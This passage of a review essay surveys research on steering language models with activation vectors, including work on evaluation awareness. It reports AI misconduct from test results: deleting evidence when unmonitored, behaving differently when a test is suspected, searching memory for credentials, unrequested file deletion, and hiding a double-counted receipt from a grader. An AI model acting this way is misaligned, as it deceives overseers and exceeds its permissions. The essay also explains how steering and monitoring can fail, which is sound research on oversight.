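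To look for an internal cause, the researchers searched for SAE features that responded differently to questions paired with answers to other questions than to correctly matched pairs. They found 26, and setting all of them to zero during steering lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and the ESR rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity lowered neither rate. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts happen without them. About half of the 26 were more active in on-topic text, so the set does not simply detect off-topic writing. In a small check on 20 new questions, removing all 26 features cut the ESR rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, or from about 12 responses to 9.

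### One sentence of prompt against the vector

The result most relevant to the balance between steering and prompting comes from adding a sentence to the question, instructing the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic.

| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Question alone | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Restarted and improved | 3.8% | 14.8% |

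The effect grew with model size across the five models. First attempts scored about the same with and without the sentence, so the sentence did not stop the vector from derailing the answer. It made the model more likely to abandon a derailed answer, and about half of the restarts still succeeded. McKenzie and colleagues caution that the sentence may only make restart phrases more likely, and that larger models might produce these phrases more readily for unrelated reasons. Even so, the share of answers that recovered almost quadrupled, and anyone who can prompt the model can add such a sentence.

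This seems to conflict with the tests on Gemma models in which a steering vector kept a rule in force while users' messages defeated the system prompt. But the Gemma vector kept something out of an answer that could otherwise stay on topic, so the model had little to correct, whereas the vector here forced in a topic that clearly did not belong. A prompt probably works best against steering when the steered text looks wrong for the question.

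A small model can also learn to restart. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic answers that wander off topic, admit it and start again, training it to predict only the correction. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. Steering the model during this training might have taught it to recover better, but the researchers did not do so.

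### How much of the gap is size?

Llama-3.3-70B, the largest and newest Llama in the test, was the only model with an ESR rate above 1%. All three Gemma models stayed below 1%, even though the largest has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Four other judge models regraded a sample of 1,000 responses and also ranked Llama-3.3-70B first, so the choice of judge does not explain the gap. McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of scale from the effects of architecture and training.

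Part of the gap may come from where the researchers steered each model. The 70B model had 47 layers left after the layer where the vector was added, and the 8B model had 13. The researchers suggest that steering at an earlier layer gives a model more computation to correct the disturbance.

The ESR rate also leaves out responses that drift back on topic without an explicit self-correction. The researchers tried a second judge that looked for gradual recoveries, but dropped it because it gave its highest-rated responses an average of 8.2 out of 10, while a human rated them 3.3. It is therefore unknown whether smaller models recover this way more often than large ones. Hodgeson (2026) calls the evidence on scaling preliminary in *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, a summary published by AE Studio, the company where the work was done. The company plans to test more models under a grant from the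 UK AI Security Institute.

### Steering Gemma 3 toward false answers

A model might also resist being steered away from facts it has learned. Bostock (2026), in *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, had Claude run a quick test of this on the Gemma 3 models. The steering vector was the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in a sentence about what kind of bird a caracara is. Bostock asked the steered models what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon) and counted the answers that contained "owl" at each steering strength. Five simple Python tasks measured damage to the models' other abilities.

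The usable range of steering strengths shrank as the models grew. The largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer, so no strength worked. In the Llama results, by contrast, the larger model stayed fluent under steering for longer. Bostock also ran two more questions on the three smallest models, steering toward Sydney instead of Canberra and Venus instead of Mercury. The pattern was the same, though the planet question was the easiest to steer.

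The test is too small to establish a trend. The largest models were tested on a single question, and one failed coding task out of five changes the damage score by 20 points. An answer that says a caracara is not an owl would also count as a success. The first vector contrasts two wrong answers, so it pushes the model from "hawk" to "owl" and may do little to lower the probability of the correct answer, "falcon".

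Commenters on the post objected mainly to the method, and recommended steering more layers and asking more varied questions. One argued that larger models may represent concepts in more complicated shapes, so that adding a straight vector pushes the activations somewhere unnatural, which a better vector might avoid. Another had steered through the model's weights instead, on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and had seen no clear limit as model size increased. Bostock agreed that better methods should be tested, and attributed part of the difficulty to possible inexperience with steering.

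Bostock suggests in the comments that larger models recall facts through stronger mechanisms spread over more layers, so a vector at one layer would leave enough of the mechanisms in other layers intact to produce the right answer. That would make well-known facts harder to override in large models without making steering harder in general. Trained vectors steered Gemma-3-27B toward ordinary concepts slightly better than they steered Gemma-3-12B, which fits this explanation. Bostock chose false facts to imitate a practical use of steering, making a model believe that nobody is testing it. But a model's guess about whether it is being tested is probably less firmly fixed than its knowledge of Canberra.

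### Can models report that someone is steering them?

A model that could detect a steering vector directly would not need to see errors in its own text first. Lindsey (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey built vectors for 50 random words, told the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. An answer counted only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Requiring the claim to come first rules out cases where the model works out the answer from what it has already written.

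Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, around two thirds of the way through the model, and never reported a thought when there was none. They were the most capable models tested, but among the other Claude models, capability was only weakly linked to detection. Anthropic does not publish the models' sizes, so the results cannot show whether parameter count affects detection.

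Later researchers used open models and had to rule out the possibility that steering simply made a model more likely to say yes. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that this bias accounts for everything Llama-3.1-8B appeared to detect. Steering raised the model's preference for "yes" just as much when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater. They therefore switched to a task in which a general bias toward "yes" cannot help. The model sees several numbered sentences, the researchers steer only the tokens of one, and the model has to say which. With five sentences, guessing is right 20% of the time.

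At the best layer and strength for each model, detection accuracy was at or below chance for the 1B-parameter Llama, about 65% for the 3B and about 88% for the 8B. The 2B, 4B and 26B Gemma 4 models identified which of two sentences had received the stronger vector about 85%, 90% and 95% of the time. This is the clearest size trend in detection, but it describes the best setting for each model. In a version with ten sentences, where chance is 10%, the 3B and 8B Llama models averaged only 14.4% and 16.8% across all layers and strengths.

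Training on the ten-sentence task reversed the order of the models. The 1B model rose from 9.6% to 60.6%, while the 3B reached 34.7% and the 8B reached 28.3%. A small model can therefore learn to locate a vector even if it fails to do so before training.

### Very large models, and what they detect

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's test on two of the largest open models, with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B claimed to detect a vector in up to 53.9% of coherent answers, depending on the layer, and Llama 3.1 405B in up to 31.7%. Neither model gave a false alarm in the 30 to 50 trials without steering. Llama has more parameters but detected steering less often, although the two models are hard to compare by size because Qwen3-235B uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each token.

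Both models were much worse at naming the concept. Almost three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and later fill in a common, concrete word. Some claims of an injected thought are also a response to the style of question. At one setting, Qwen said in 29% of answers that it felt as though it had hands, although it claimed an injected thought more often.

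In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that pushed the model toward a concept only through the prompt, without injecting anything into its activations. Four open models often reported injections in these trials, even when instructed to tell the two apart. The models may therefore be detecting any unusual state, including one that an odd prompt produces.

A model may also detect the vector without reporting it. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model about it. The probability of "yes" barely rose, from 0.2% without steering to 0.3% with it. With an added document explaining how a model might detect such a change, the probability was 0.8% without steering and 39.9% with it. The logit lens showed a strong "yes" signal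 in the later layers, but the last two or three layers weakened it.

The same test gave mixed results in larger models. Accuracy (chance is 50%) was 69.6% for the 32B model with the explanatory document and 88.6% for Qwen2.5-72B. In Llama-3.3-70B, which is similar in size to Qwen2.5-72B, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below chance. The Qwen results may show an effect of size, but the Llama result is a reason not to extrapolate from them.

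### Detection comes mostly from post-training

Lindsey found that none of the base models he tested could distinguish steered trials from unsteered ones. They often claimed to detect a thought, but about as often in unsteered trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) found the same in the base version of Gemma 3 27B, which claimed detection in about 40% of both steered and unsteered trials. The chat version detected 10.8% of vectors at one steering strength, with no false alarms.

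They then tested OLMo-3.1-32B at each stage of its post-training to find where the change occurred. After supervised fine-tuning, the model still claimed to detect steering more often when it was not being steered than when it was. After direct preference optimisation, the model made almost no false claims and detected some real vectors. Preference training applied directly to the base model had a similar effect, but more training on the good answers alone did not. The improvement seems to come from learning the contrast between a better and a worse answer.

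Other parts of post-training hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma 3 27B's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, with false alarms at 7.3%. They suspect that chat models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this denial extends to injected ones. This increase was much larger than the differences between model sizes in most of these tests. They also found that Qwen3-235B detected vectors more often than Gemma 3 27B across several prompts, but the two models come from different developers and had different post-training.

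### Detecting steering does not stop it

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven chat models to detect steering, using vectors for 500 concepts, and tested detection on 121 other concepts. To test whether the models could resist steering, they asked five of the models factual questions while steering them toward a particular wrong answer, and averaged the steering success rate over six strengths.

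| Model | Detection before training | Detection after | Steered to the wrong answer before | Steered to the wrong answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | not tested | not tested |
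| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | not tested | not tested |

Before training, models of every size rarely detected steering, and detection did not increase with size. After training, the larger model did better in both the Qwen and Llama families, but Gemma 2 9B beat Llama 3 70B. The gap between the Llama models is also uncertain, because in a separate test of different layers the 8B model detected 88% of vectors at about the same relative depth. None of the trained models falsely reported steering on unsteered text.

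Every model that learned to detect steering became easier to steer. At high strengths, the untrained models often produced garbled text, which doesn't count as the wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 32B model's answers were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer more often, so the training probably widened the usable range of steering strengths. The training may also have done more general damage, since the trained Qwen 32B model complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, compared with 1% before. Rivera and Africa conclude that a model can report a steering vector without using that report to counteract it, and suggest that resistance would need separate training.

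The wrong-answer column can also be used to check Bostock's result. Steering the untrained Qwen models toward false answers succeeded 24.2% of the time at 7B and 21.2% at 32B, a much smaller decline than the collapse in Gemma 3.

### Do later layers repair the activations?

One of Bostock's commenters attributed steering resistance to self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for damage to earlier ones. Researchers first studied self-repair by removing components. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) shows that removing an attention head can hurt a model's performance less than expected, partly because the final normalisation step enlarges whatever remains. Steering adds to the residual stream, so the same step would shrink everything, including the vector. That dampens steering a little but doesn't change the vector's share of the residual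 stream.

A more relevant mechanism acts between neighbouring layers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, the two additions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Each layer therefore cancels part of what the previous layer added, and cancels more when the previous layer adds more. The researchers suggest this is why steering often needs such large strengths.

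The pattern develops during pretraining and appears in a model with only 1 billion parameters, so it is not unique to large models. More layers could still mean more correction. This could explain why the 70B Llama 3 model needed a higher strength to match the 8B model, but so could a difference in activation lengths. If the layers remove a fixed share of the vector, a higher strength can make up for it.

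*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of repair that stronger steering cannot always overcome. The researchers compared activations from real text with artificial ones that had similar statistics. The layers processed the two differently at first, but after several layers the artificial activations behaved more like real ones, as if the model had moved them to a more natural region. The researchers call these regions basins because the layers draw nearby activations together inside them. A small push leaves an activation in its original basin, a well-chosen push moves it into the next, and a push that is too large overshoots.

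In one experiment, steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese at the best fixed strength made the next token Chinese 74.8% of the time on web text. Choosing the strength for each token so that the activation landed in the Chinese basin raised this to 77.9%. The gain is modest, but it supports the idea that steering sometimes fails because the activation misses the target basin.

All of these models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the work does not show whether basins change with size. If basins were narrower or further apart in larger models, a single strength would suit fewer tokens, and the usable range would shrink as it did in Bostock's test. An experiment could show whether larger models repair more by adding a vector of equal relative strength to several sizes of one model family and measuring how much of it survives each later layer.

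## What does the trend mean for the future use of steering?

Steering will probably matter less for everyday control of a model, because prompting does this better as models improve. It will remain useful for tasks that no prompt can do, such as suppressing a model's belief that it is in a test. Anthropic has steered its largest models for this purpose since 2025 and reports real but mostly small effects. Bostock forecasts that even this use may soon fail, because large models recover from weak steering and break under strong steering.

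### When an instruction would do

An instruction is usually enough to make a chatbot sound more cheerful or give shorter answers, and instructions like these work better on newer models. Steering takes a good deal more effort, which its results would have to justify. Someone must build a vector, choose a layer, a token and a strength, and check what else the vector changes. They may have to repeat this work for the next version of the model, because the same vector may have a different effect there. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that the effects of individual SAE features in Claude Mythos Preview often changed during post-training.

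Steering has some advantages even here. Its strength can be increased gradually, unlike that of an instruction, and on 8- and 9-billion-parameter models it beat a one-sentence prompt on emotions and personality. But those results come from small models and short prompts. The benchmark gap is the right measure for this kind of task, and there is little reason to steer if prompting scores higher and takes fewer resources.

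### When no instruction would do

A prompt can change what a model writes without changing what the model treats as true. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives an example from MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. Mythos 5.1 went along more often than other recent Claude models with system prompts that asked for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked, but it still recognised in its written reasoning that the claims were false.

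Prompts can do only so much about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Testers want to know how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. They could add a sentence insisting that the situation is real, but a tester would write the same thing, so the model may not believe it. Steering can instead reduce the activations that represent the suspicion. Prompting's lead on AxBench hardly matters here. The useful comparison is between steering with the concept's vector and steering with a random vector of the same length, which shows whether the behaviour changed because of the concept or only because any disturbance of that size would have changed it.

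Steering also helps researchers find out what a concept does inside a model. A prompt that mentions danger adds words and perhaps an implied request, whereas steering changes the model's activations along one direction without changing the text.

Another use of steering is maintaining a behaviour when users try to argue the model out of it, which a prompt can't reliably do. RePS vectors maintained the behaviour on Gemma models when users' messages overrode the system prompt.

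### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of steering a frontier model. The Claude results show whether steering still works on some of the most capable models, but not how its effects change with parameter count, because the models' sizes are unpublished.

The researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of sentences. For one of these, they subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered away from each vector, one at a time, at every token position.

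They chose the strengths by hand, looking for the largest effect without much loss of coherence, and a classifier removed garbled answers. Within each experiment, every SAE vector had the same relative strength, but the four sentence-pair vectors did not, so comparisons between the two groups are rough.

The main test used 100 honeypot prompts, which are invented situations that tempt the model to misbehave. In one, the model can delete evidence of its own misconduct while nobody is logging its actions. The table also includes two smaller tests.

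| Test | Unsteered: mentions a test | Unsteered: misbehaves | Steered: misbehaves | Older Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the honeypots, all 14 vectors made the model mention a test less often. The 8–9% figure is the highest for any vector, and most gave zero or 1 to 5%. Ten random SAE vectors of the same length as the chosen SAE features also reduced these mentions, but by less, and none produced misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the concept matters, at least for the SAE features. The sabotage result is much weaker evidence, because a few percent of 50 prompts is only one or a few cases.

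In one honeypot, the unsteered model refused to delete the files and never mentioned a test. With one of the vectors suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted them. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the unsteered model had suspected a test without writing it down. But the steered model wrote no reasoning about the deletion, whereas the unsteered model usually does when it misbehaves. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have made the model reason less well.

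Steering had a larger effect on an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. Almost any of the vectors stopped it from mentioning a test at all, and in some cases it misbehaved more than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that the final version had become better behaved for reasons unrelated to evaluation awareness. Further training may instead have made the final version harder to steer. Both explanations predict similar results, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

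When another model played out 50 scenarios with Sonnet 4.5 over many turns, the researchers had to steer at a lower strength to keep Sonnet 4.5 coherent. Several vectors still increased concerning behaviour, mostly compliance with harmful instructions, but never beyond the level of the older Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. A strength that is safe for single answers may therefore be too high for an agent that works for hours.

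### Later Claude models

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic again found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary by thezvi, gives two possible explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or thinking about tests may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the habit would protect it in real use too. The commentary also notes that steering made the model write less about tests but often had little effect on its unwritten awareness of them. If so, a steered model may sometimes still believe it is being tested without saying so.

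In Anthropic's Mythos Preview experiments, researchers used automatically written pairs of prompts to build three vectors, one each for recognising a test, being sensitive to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. They suppressed each vector at all layers at once with a strength of 0.1, where 1.0 would match the average activation norm in the middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength that kept strange outputs negligible. As controls, they used vectors built from harmless pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

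Suppressing the three vectors moderately increased misbehaviour, with the largest effect on cooperation with human misuse. Deception barely changed, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The steered model still misbehaved less than the unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, so the released model may differ.

This kind of steering increased deception more sharply in Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, than in any earlier Claude model, and Anthropic called the result moderately concerning. The effects are therefore not shrinking steadily from one model to the next.

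The need for such tests is growing. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. In the Mythos Preview tests, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of evaluation awareness, which the model usually didn't put in writing. The rate was about 0.3% in about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company. A model's behaviour in tests may therefore depend on an awareness of being evaluated that it rarely has in real work.

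Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 extends steering to grader awareness, a model's thinking about whoever will score its work. Steering Mythos 5 against grader awareness changed how it communicated in coding tasks. Anthropic also suppressed evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, as it had in earlier models.

The next two cards rely more on reading activations than on changing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns an activation into a short text description. In an expense-auditing task, Opus 5 noticed that it was about to count a receipt twice and wrote that it would point this out. The tool's description of its activations at that point included the idea that a grader probably wouldn't care. The final answer included the double count without mentioning it. The September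 card for Mythos 5.1 uses the same tool.

Neither card reports steering in its section on model internals, and neither gives a reason, so the change is not evidence that steering had stopped working. Reading activations also can't replace steering here, because it can show that a model suspects a test but not what the model would have done without that suspicion.

### Finding out what a concept does

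Anthropic also steered Mythos Preview to learn why it sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. The researchers truncated real coding sessions just before the destructive step, then steered the model as it continued from there.

Steering with vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did vectors for cautious or perfectionist personas. In unsteered sessions, positive emotion vectors were also more active than usual just before a destructive step. A developer who steered a model to sound calmer might therefore make it more reckless as a side effect, and a benchmark that scores only concept, instruction and fluency would probably not detect the change.

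Stronger steering sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials for a task and searched the memory of running programs for them. When the researchers strongly amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model searched memory less often, because it more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Suppressing the feature also made the search less common, but in that case the model did the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification reduced it.

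Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it, and that the disapproval has the stronger effect at high strengths. The reversal happened well before the text became incoherent. A tester who tried only one strength could conclude that the feature causes the behaviour or prevents it, depending on the strength.

### Steering inside a product

The examples above are experiments, but in June 2026 Anthropic described a safeguard for a released model, Claude Fable 5, that could have used steering on customers' requests. Willison (2026) quotes the original wording from the model's card. The safeguard applied to people asking for help building frontier language models, for instance with pretraining pipelines or chip design. It would limit how useful Fable 5 was to them through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", the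 last of which trains a small set of extra weights. Users would not see that it was active.

Hidden steering appeals to developers because users can't argue the model out of it, and users who don't know about it have no reason to look for a way round it. That secrecy also drew the criticism. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the safeguard plausibly ran against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, which says Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it isn't doing so. Within days Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes for One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* reports. Fable 5 now hands such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and users can see when this happens.

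Anthropic listed steering vectors as one of several possible methods and published no measurements of their effect, so the episode gives no evidence about how well steering works in a product. But it suggests that secretly steering a model people pay to use is hard to defend, however well the steering works.

### The forecast that steering will fail

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that anyone who relies on single-vector steering, particularly against evaluation awareness, should start planning for it to fail. The argument has four steps:

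1. Under weak steering, a model can notice that its text has gone wrong and recover. Better models understand their own text better, so they should recover from stronger steering.
2. Under strong steering, a model loses coherence and ability.
3. If the lower limit of the usable range rises towards the upper one as models improve, the range narrows and eventually closes.
4. This could happen quickly, because evaluation awareness itself developed quickly.

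Bostock compares weak steering to an intrusive thought, which most people have without acting on it, and strong steering to a delusion, which makes a person less effective at everything. One commenter replied that Bostock gives too little reason to think models work this way. The argument doesn't depend on the comparison, though, because it is based on the two limits.

For the fourth step, Bostock compares steering resistance with models' ability to recognise tests. In March 2024, Claude 3 Opus remarked that a test looked artificial. By September 2025, the outside evaluator Apollo found that Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests complicated its assessment of the model. In February 2026, Apollo could not rule out that Opus 4.6 had scored well on deception tests partly because it recognised them. Steering resistance had already appeared in Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, and Bostock thinks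 it could grow at a similar pace.

The third step is the weakest. Better recovery closes the range only if the breaking point stays the same or rises more slowly, and in Hao and colleagues' sweep the 70B Llama tolerated higher strengths than the 8B model before breaking down. Bostock's own Gemma 3 test suggests the opposite, but it used only a few questions about well-known facts. The fourth step draws an analogy between recognising a test and resisting a vector, which are different abilities. A model can recognise a test from clues in the prompt alone, but to resist a vector it must undo a change in its own activations. The models that Rivera and Africa trained to detect steering also became easier to steer.

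The Claude results don't support the forecast yet, since Anthropic could still change behaviour in models far more capable than Llama 3.3 70B. Bostock concedes that more elaborate methods, such as removing SAE features, seem to work on the strongest Claude models. However, Anthropic had to keep the steering strength low on Mythos Preview to avoid strange outputs. No one has published the usable range of steering strengths for each Claude model, which would test the forecast directly.

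### Can better methods keep pace?

Commenters who objected to Bostock's method argued, in effect, that steering can improve along with the models. One compared the method to medieval surgery and asked why better techniques couldn't keep up. Some evidence supports this view, since trained vectors already far outscore difference-in-means vectors, and Anthropic steered Mythos Preview at every layer.

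The commenter who steered through the model's weights broke the weight matrices down into their main directions and learned adjustments along them, which changes how each layer computes its output, not just the activations it receives. The commenter reports that this worked better than activation steering at countering evaluation awareness, and expects it to scale better because it adjusts kinds of behaviour that pretraining has already built into the weights. The largest model tested had 12 billion parameters. If weight-based methods do prove better, developers could still control a model without prompts, but they would no longer do it by adding a vector to activations.

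Another reply was that Google's safety training may have made the open Gemma models resistant to steering, while its larger internal models remain easy to steer. Bostock thinks this is unlikely because Google releases Gemma partly for this kind of research. Bostock adds that if it happened by accident, Google should find out before relying on steering for its main models.

Bostock argues that hoping for better steering methods changes what developers are relying on. If steering were a solved problem, they could use it and turn to other work, but if it has to improve with each generation of models, someone has to keep finding new methods, and a safety test that depends on steering is only as good as the latest one. Bostock calls this a worse position.

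That seems right, though how much worse depends on whether testers can tell when steering has failed. Incoherent text is easy to notice, but a model might stop mentioning tests while still suspecting one, as the Opus 4.6 result suggests, and that is hard to detect. Testers would then see good behaviour and wrongly conclude that the model behaves well when it does not suspect a test.

One way to check whether steering removes a model's belief that it is being tested, and not just its statements to that effect, is to use a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes work on models deliberately trained to act differently in evaluations. If steering makes such a model behave in a test as it does elsewhere, it has probably removed the belief. Repeating the check at several model sizes would show whether steering becomes less effective as models grow.

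### Models built for steering

Another way to keep steering working is to train the model with concepts that people can adjust. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* does this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens a block at a time instead of always writing the next one.

Guide Labs first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of training text. It then placed a concept module between the model's last layer and the step that scores the vocabulary. The module splits the activation h into three parts:

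h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known part is a sum of learned concept vectors, each multiplied by how active its concept is. The unknown part is the same kind of sum, over concepts that the model learns on its own, and the remainder is whatever is left. The developers randomly dropped the remainder during training, which pushes the model to rely on the concepts for its predictions. Because the scoring step is linear, each concept's contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly.

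To steer, a user picks a concept and adds its vector, scaled to length 1, to the activations at every masked position from a chosen layer onwards. Ordinary steering has to estimate the vector from examples, whereas here it is one of the model's own parameters. The module also helps with the problem of setting strengths:

steering strength = target / largest score increase per unit of the vector

Suppose, for example, that the target is 10. A concept whose vector raises some token's score by 0.5 per unit gets a strength of 20, and one that raises a score by 2 per unit gets a strength of 5. One setting then has a similar maximum effect for every concept. But the calculation is exact only for a vector added at the very end, and Guide Labs also adds it at earlier layers, where later layers can still change it.

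Guide Labs claims that models built this way become easier to interpret as they grow. It reports that, across training runs spanning a more than 1,000-fold range of computing power, larger runs predicted concepts more accurately, separated known from unknown concepts better, sent more of the prediction through concepts and matched concept vectors more closely to their labels. The loss in capability stayed small and did not grow. By its account, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The module takes up 4% of the parameters and would take up less than 1% at frontier scale.

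These are the developer's own claims, and the four trends describe how the model represents concepts, not how well it responds to steering. An accurate concept vector should help most when steering fails because the direction was poorly estimated. It helps less when the model recovers from steering, because the model can still read what it has just written and change course. The extrapolation to frontier scale also starts from an 8-billion-parameter model, a size at which ordinary steering already works fairly well.

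The approach also can't help with models that already exist, since the concept module has to be trained in from the start. It is also unclear whether the approach would help with evaluation awareness. The library comes from tags on documents, whereas a model's suspicion that it is being tested is a judgement about its own situation. If that judgement ended up among the unknown concepts, testers would have to find it first, much as they search for SAE features now.
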